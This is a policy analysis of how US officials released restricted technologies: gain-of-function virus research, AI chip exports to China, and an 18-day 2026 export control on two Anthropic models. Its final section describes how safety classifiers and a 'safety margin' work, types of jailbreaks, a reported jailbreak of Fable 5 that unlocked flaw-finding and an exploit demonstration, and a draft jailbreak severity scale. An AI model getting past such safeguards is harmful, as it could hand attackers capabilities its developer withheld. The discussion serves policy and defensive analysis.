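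On October 17, 2014, the White House suspended new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH told researchers to halt about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half of them.

Experts' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of an accidental pandemic for each year that a laboratory worked with a virulent, transmissible flu virus, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier took account of his own laboratory's precautions and calculated less than one every 33 billion years. The difference came mainly from assumptions about how often trained workers become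 infected and whether an infected worker would start an outbreak.

In 2016, Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, completed a study of risks and benefits that the government had commissioned. Because data on laboratory accidents were poor, Gryphon mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic. It found that most of the changes it studied would add little risk, but a few could make an escaped virus substantially more dangerous. Some experiments could help scientists improve vaccines or decide which natural viruses to watch, though other methods could provide some of these benefits.

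Comparing viruses showed officials which projects needed the most attention, but not whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, because whether doubling a risk is acceptable may depend on how large it was to begin with. Critics of the research raised this objection at the time. Gryphon's defenders could reply that an absolute estimate based on poor accident data would have looked more precise than it was.

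In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It was most concerned about experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board found that existing policies did not cover all such work. It also concluded that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, and it recommended reviewing the most worrying proposals before funding them.

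The White House published guidance for such reviews in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework on December 19 of that year. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began. Agencies such as the NIH referred proposals for research they thought might create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic to a group of officials with expertise in science, security, ethics and law. The group considered whether the research was sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Officials could then approve the proposal, reject it or require changes. The framework generally exempted routine disease surveillance and vaccine development.

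### Experiments in one case, a procedure in the other

The two releases relied on different kinds of evidence because the fears were different. Scientists could expose mice to bacteria carrying a mouse virus and see whether the mice fell ill, but they could not ethically test whether an altered flu virus would spread among people, and ferret experiments can only suggest the answer. A few more years without an accident also could not settle a dispute between risk estimates of one in 10,000 and one in 33 billion.

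The NIH could exempt a whole class of genetic engineering work once it understood the K-12 bacterium, but officials kept judging proposals for research on dangerous viruses one at a time. Reviewers can reject a badly designed project or require better safeguards, but their review does not reduce uncertainty about how likely an accident is. Approving a project under the 2017 framework therefore depended more on the reviewers' judgment than exempting K-12 had.

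Critics argued that outsiders had no way to assess that judgment. In 2019 journalists revealed that the department had approved H5N1 projects from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without announcing it. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the department had disclosed neither the reviewers' names nor their reasons. Officials replied that grant applications contain unpublished ideas and other confidential information, and that reviewers need to speak frankly. Those are reasons to remove some details, but they do not explain why the department could not publish a short account of its reasons for approving each project.

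The framework also covered very little research, and by early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. The advisory board had expected only a small subset of research to qualify, and reviewing more projects could have delayed useful work on vaccines, so the low number was not in itself a failure. But the agency funding a project decided whether to refer it, and the framework did not clearly define what an agency should "reasonably anticipate." For example, the NIH never referred a grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan, because its staff decided that the viruses involved did not meet the definition. Critics disputed that decision after Covid-19 appeared. Whether or not the decision was right, an agency that wants to fund research has some incentive to read the definition narrowly.

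### The 2025 order

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks regulation, reports that the order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete. The suspension reversed the 2017 decision to resume funding after about seven and a half years.

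The science office missed its deadline of September 2, 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the replacement, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and the government published it on July 28.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and abroad. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries "of concern," which officials have not yet listed.

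Research that only might produce one of those outcomes can receive funding after an independent body reviews it. The body makes sure that the project does not fall under the ban, if necessary after changes to the experiment. Unlike the 2017 reviewers, it cannot recommend a dangerous experiment on the grounds that the benefits justify the risk. However, according to a footnote, officials should weigh the possible medical benefits of some research against the harm, so benefits may still influence whether a project counts as dangerous.

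Some of the new requirements address the old complaints. The review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed. Each year it may audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not covered. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Violators can lose their current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The ban does not apply to privately funded research, and extending it to such research would require a new law. It also generally does not apply to purely computational work.

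Reactions have been mixed. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a longtime critic of risky virology, welcomes the use of judgment in borderline cases because no list could anticipate every experiment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. Both points are reasonable, but vague wording is particularly harmful when a mistake can end a laboratory's funding, since researchers may avoid useful work that is probably allowed.

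Under the new policy, flagged projects must stay paused until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body is due by October 18, 2026, and guidance for research institutions by November 17. However, another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would extend the wait to January 2027. Projects that might be dangerous can then go to the review body, but those that meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research will remain ineligible for federal money.

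## AI chips for China: release by license, with a share of the revenue

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of simple calculations needed to train and run an AI model. The United States began to restrict sales of the best ones to China in October 2022, but since 2025 it has allowed some of them to be sold there again. Officials decide on each license, as they did for research on dangerous viruses. Under two new conditions, the government takes a share of the revenue, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's American sales.

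### What the 2022 controls limited

The Biden administration introduced the controls on October 7, 2022, to keep China from getting processors that could support advanced AI and military uses. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), a website of policy essays, the controls reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy but did not achieve all their goals. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, kept selling slightly slower chips to Chinese customers.

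The main limit uses a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length means a maker can't change the TPP much by choosing a different length.

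AI developers link thousands of chips to train one model, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Buyers could do the same with computers under the limits of the 1990s.

### The H20: three months of restriction

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the Biden administration's export limits. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July (Tom's Hardware, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). In August, President Trump announced he would grant the export licenses if Nvidia paid the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, a smaller American chip designer, accepted a similar deal.

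The H20 was as powerful in July as in April, so the reversal was a change of policy, not a response to a new safeguard. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, criticized the reversal in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). She argued that China wanted to make its own advanced AI chips but could not yet, and that the H20 would help it through the shortage.

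### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. TradingPedia's *Washington Clears Nvidia H200 AI Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training models and five times as fast at running them. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, could still not be sold to China.

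The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 38 days after the announcement and without a public comment period. Exporters still need a license, but the Bureau now judges applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. This differs from the 1990s, when officials released fast computers by raising a threshold.

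To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which matters particularly for running models. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company can apply for chips for a data center in Shanghai, but it should expect a refusal if the data center is in Malaysia.

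The volume cap limits the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since that model went on sale there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to such customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. All past American sales count, so an older chip starts with a large allowance. Because the cap applies to each model separately, it does not limit the total computing power that China can buy.

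Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay any American order for their advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality meant for American users. These conditions protect American customers but do not affect what a Chinese buyer does with the chips.

Before export, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States, but it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connections to other chips are no better than the license application states. The test would catch an exporter passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chip or for what.

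The conditions on customers cover use:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no barred user will get remote access to them.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips.
- The exporter must list any cloud customers, who rent the chips' computing power remotely, if they or their parent companies are based in China, Russia or six other countries.
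- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users the license does not name, unless the Bureau agrees.

Read literally, the last condition would stop a cloud customer from publishing the weights of such a model, as many Chinese developers do. It is hard to see how an American exporter could enforce this. The Bureau promises to check exporters' statements routinely, but much of the information in them has to come from the Chinese buyer.

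### Collecting the 25%

The government's 25% comes from a separate proclamation that Trump signed on January 14, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The rule does not mention it. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the proclamation puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there.

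Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan. The easier review covers only chips exported from the United States after testing there, so to qualify, Nvidia has to import the chips and pay the tariff instead of shipping them straight to China.

The payment does very little for security. A chip can train the same models whether or not its seller has paid the Treasury. A tariff might reduce the number sold if Nvidia passed on the cost, but the volume cap limits sales more directly. Bringing the chips to the United States allows testing there, though officials could require that without a charge. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more licenses, which may make a cautious review harder.

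Trump defended the policy on economic as well as security grounds. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. A share of the revenue does benefit taxpayers, but it does not indicate whether the sale is safe.

### Is the payment legal?

The U.S. Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. In August 2025 the law professor Ilya Somin argued in Reason that the 15% share was such a tax, but he doubted that a court would hear a case soon. To sue, someone must show that the payment has injured them, and the most obviously injured companies, Nvidia and AMD, had accepted the deal.

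In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Vivian Dong (2026) was more optimistic about a lawsuit. She pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application, and argued that only Congress can impose a tax. She thought anyone harmed by the licenses could sue, because Trump's statements suggest that he would not have allowed the licenses without the payments. Possible plaintiffs include rival chipmakers, AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers whose orders arrive late.

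The government would probably argue that the 25% is an import tariff under a 1962 trade law that allows tariffs for national security, and that it has no legal connection with the license. Dong argued that this separation is only formal, since the seller must pay the tariff to use the license.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave an account in December 2026 that supports her reading. After Nvidia's general counsel testified to Congress, Meeks said that Trump had first wanted 50% of the profits from H200 sales, that the lawyer objected, and that the administration then devised the tariff to get around the Constitution. Meeks opposes the sales and was describing someone else's testimony, and even an accurate account would not settle whether the tariff is illegal. The ban on license fees clearly covers the original 15% share. Whether it also covers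 the tariff depends on whether a court looks at the legal form or the practical effect.

### From approval to delivery

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact number approved. The table combines these figures with press reports of what happened to the chips.

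| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| Shipped under these approvals by May 2026 | None |
| Shipped by July 2026 | "Very few" |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, gave the July description in testimony, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. Licensing caused part of the delay, because applications had piled up after Trump's announcement. The Bureau also approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested. Alibaba, for instance, got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

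But the Chinese government seems to have been the larger obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and were considering letting companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. Within weeks, Chinese customs officers had delayed or refused some H200 shipments, according to Financial Times sources cited in Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

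Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products in the quarter ending October 25. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. It cannot include full payment for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200.

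On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason, though it was under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days earlier after reports that American officials suspected a woman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him later that month after Trump intervened, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

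### Would the sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies with access to good American chips will have less reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei would have less money to improve its products, and Chinese developers would keep building their software around American hardware. Centre Law Group's *The Chips Are Down* adds that export controls give the United States power only as long as its rivals need American chips, and that a complete ban encourages them to stop needing them. Administration officials therefore presented the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell and selling nothing.

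Press reports attributed Trump's decision partly to Huawei's progress. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, questioned this evidence in a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that the progress came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it unaided. If he was right, the controls were working when Trump relaxed them. He asked the Commerce Department for its analysis. The January rule contains no finding that comparable Chinese chips were available in sufficient quantity, as the foreign availability test would have required.

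China's response does not clearly favor either side. Beijing may have held back the H200 because it feared the dependence that American officials hoped for. If so, this suggests that the officials' theory was sound. But Washington cannot create this dependence by itself, because Beijing can admit American chips when Chinese companies badly need them and block the rest, so that Huawei keeps most of its customers. Under such a policy, the United States would give China some computing power without slowing China's chip industry much. The small deliveries to large internet companies are consistent with this policy but do not prove it.

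Another argument for release is that Chinese revenue helps American companies pay for research. Nvidia hardly needs this help now. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, the company earned $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion in revenue in the same quarter, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that revenue. The argument would be stronger if China let in far more chips or if demand fell elsewhere.

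### What China would gain

The main argument against the sales is that the chips, though a generation old, still add to China's total computing power. If all 879,868 approved chips performed like H200s, the Institute for Progress's ratios imply that they could do as much training work as about 590,000 Blackwell chips. For running models, they would match only about 180,000. These figures are rough because the speed of a large system also depends on its software and the connections between chips.

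There was little doubt that China wanted the chips. In Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025), Democratic senators cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that its biggest obstacle to competing with American companies was a lack of advanced American chips. The senators warned that the H200 would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks. They did not estimate how much, and so few chips have arrived that there is little evidence to judge by.

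The approvals also cast doubt on the customer checks. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received permission for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total, and all four now appear on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Only Tencent was on the list when the Bureau approved its licenses. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026 but quickly removed them, then listed them again in June. Being listed does not prove that a company will give chips to the army, but Chris McGuire, a former American official, questioned whether the Bureau had carried out a serious security review.

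Chinese developers can get around even strict conditions on licensed sales by using smuggled chips or renting computing power. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the developers may have obtained the chips illegally or used them in a data center abroad. The January rule's laboratory tests would not have prevented either, because they cover only licensed exports.

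### Congress in December 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through overseas data centers. Congress was meanwhile preparing broader limits. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures in the annual defense bill, which still had to pass:

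- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict chip-making equipment for China, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies.

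The ban on Blackwell-class chips would not by itself stop sales of the H200, a previous-generation chip. But the Overwatch Act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rule changes, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This could make it harder for a later administration to release a better chip as quickly as Trump released the H200.

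Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to report their chips' locations using its software. The announcement weakens the technical objection, at least for chips in the data centers of cooperative customers, but smugglers would have a strong incentive to disable the software.

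### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes it as a global licensing system for advanced chips and closed AI models. The rule let close allies buy chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar most sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

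The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not weights the developer had published. As with the earlier exemption for published source code, a developer could free a powerful model from the control by publishing its weights.

Reason's article objected that the rule would hold back innovation and hurt American businesses. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, about four months after it was published and just before companies had to comply, so there is no record of how the caps or the control on weights would have worked.

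The 2025 rule would have limited where chips could go worldwide, including to friendly countries where Chinese companies might rent computing power. The 2026 rule set conditions for licensed sales to China itself. Its cap rose with American sales of each chip, whereas the 2025 rule would have set an allowance for each country. The Bureau did not address overseas data centers in general until November 2026.

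Rescinding the rule ended its direct control on model weights, but the H200 conditions later restricted the transfer of some weights trained on licensed chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by letter.

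## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: eighteen days under export control

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by letter. Customers use these models over the internet and, unlike with chips, never receive a copy. Officials withdrew the control after 18 days, compared with three months for the H20 chip.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives most of the dates below. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the number of organizations cleared on June 26.

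| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small group of vetted organizations |
| June 12 | Commerce required a license for any foreign access, and Anthropic shut both models down | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted selected users of Mythos 5 | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and agencies, once Anthropic reconnected them |
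| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models | Nobody | The approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | The approved US organizations |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program by early June.

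Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The company also added safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards cover cybersecurity and some biology, although Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards.

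The cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to search a program for flaws, which attackers and defenders both do. Finally, they block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users.

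The margin matters when someone finds a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Much of the argument in June was about which kind of jailbreak the government had learned of.

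### The June 12 letter

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

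Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had prompted the order, which came three days after the launch. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of their report.

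David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused, as recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks considered the weakness grave and called the export control a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not mention such a request, but Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

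The officials had good reason to worry. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that defeated all of them would give anyone with an account a model that Anthropic considered unsuitable for the public. Officials can't know immediately how much a newly reported jailbreak unlocks, and a short pause might do far less harm than a wave of attacks. The argument for a pause is strongest in the first few days and gets weaker as testing shows how far the jailbreak goes.

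Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

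Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

The objection about the standard is sound if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, and that claim had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

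Critics could also suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI also limited a new model at officials' request, which suggests they had a broader concern about such models. That request, though, was not a legal order like the one Anthropic received.

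The shutdown hurt some of the people the government would have wanted to help. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. And it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models, though some of those researchers might have helped fix the weakness.

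### Vetted users before the public

On June 26 Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed under control. He wrote in a letter that talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners," according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to the letter listed the approved organizations. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

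Releasing Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, first makes sense because officials could approve its users by name. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its release depended on the safeguards. The government made a similar choice in the 1990s, when it let banks have strong encryption before the general public.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks," the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. It is unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. According to Wingrove and Metz, officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but they did not publish a standard for judging this.

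Some earlier users of Mythos 5 still lacked access after the export control was withdrawn on June 30. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to give access to more American and foreign partners in Project Glasswing. On July 9 Quartz (2026) reported that the model remained restricted to a narrow set of American organizations. Access therefore seems to have remained informally limited after the legal control ended.

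### The evidence for releasing Fable 5

Anthropic published its evidence on June 30, the day the control ended. Outsiders have little besides the company's own account.

| Claim | Who supports it | Details missing from Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can produce the results in Amazon's report | Anthropic; Stamos reached a similar conclusion | Number of attempts and each model's success rate |
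| A new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone | Number and variety of attempts |
| Government testers consider the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, reporting the testers' view | Test methods and scores |
| The new classifier blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic alone | How many more |

The comparison with weaker models bears most directly on the danger. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It names eight of these models: five of its own, two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. (Its statement of June 12 had not mentioned the demonstration.)

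This resembles the argument from foreign availability, but the comparison covers only what the jailbreak unlocked, not everything Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. In July, British and American government testers assessed a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models, tested with their outer safeguards off, averaged about 20 successes. A jailbreak that unlocked a leading closed model's full abilities would therefore have given attackers much more than Kimi K3 could.

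A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts could also still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Anthropic's monitoring could detect repeated attempts, and the company says that the few answers that might get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

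The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the government tests. Its opinion should count for more than Anthropic's, because CAISI does not profit from selling the model. But according to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of both the original safeguards and the new ones. If so, the new classifier closed a small gap in an already strong system, and it is harder to see why the public had to wait 18 days. Officials may have needed that time to establish that the gap was small. Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), but his post did not include any results.

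Programmers bear much of the inconvenience of the new classifier because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. They can still get a weaker answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra protection is worth the inconvenience.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic in his letter of June 30. According to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The press accounts include no deadlines or measurable targets.

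Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help the testers. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing. It also promised computing power for government research and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years and had worked on the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary reviews of new models.

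The final paragraph of Lutnick's letter, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, allows Commerce to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change." The second condition is broad enough to cover almost anything. Officials could restore the control as suddenly as they imposed it, because an is-informed letter needs no public rulemaking. They do not appear to have done so.

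### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft has four criteria but includes no points for them or rule for combining them.

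Suppose a tester jailbreaks a model and gets it to write a working attack on one brand of office router. Weaker public models can spot the flaw but can't write the attack. The jailbreak takes an expert two days and usually fails, and the tester reports it privately. A month later, someone else posts an easier version online that works on the first try. The table shows the scores for this invented case at both stages.

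| Criterion | What it measures | Private report | After the online post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Medium | Medium |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Low | High |
| Discoverability | How easily other people can get it | Low | High |

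Many more people can use the jailbreak after the post, so the developer should respond faster even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

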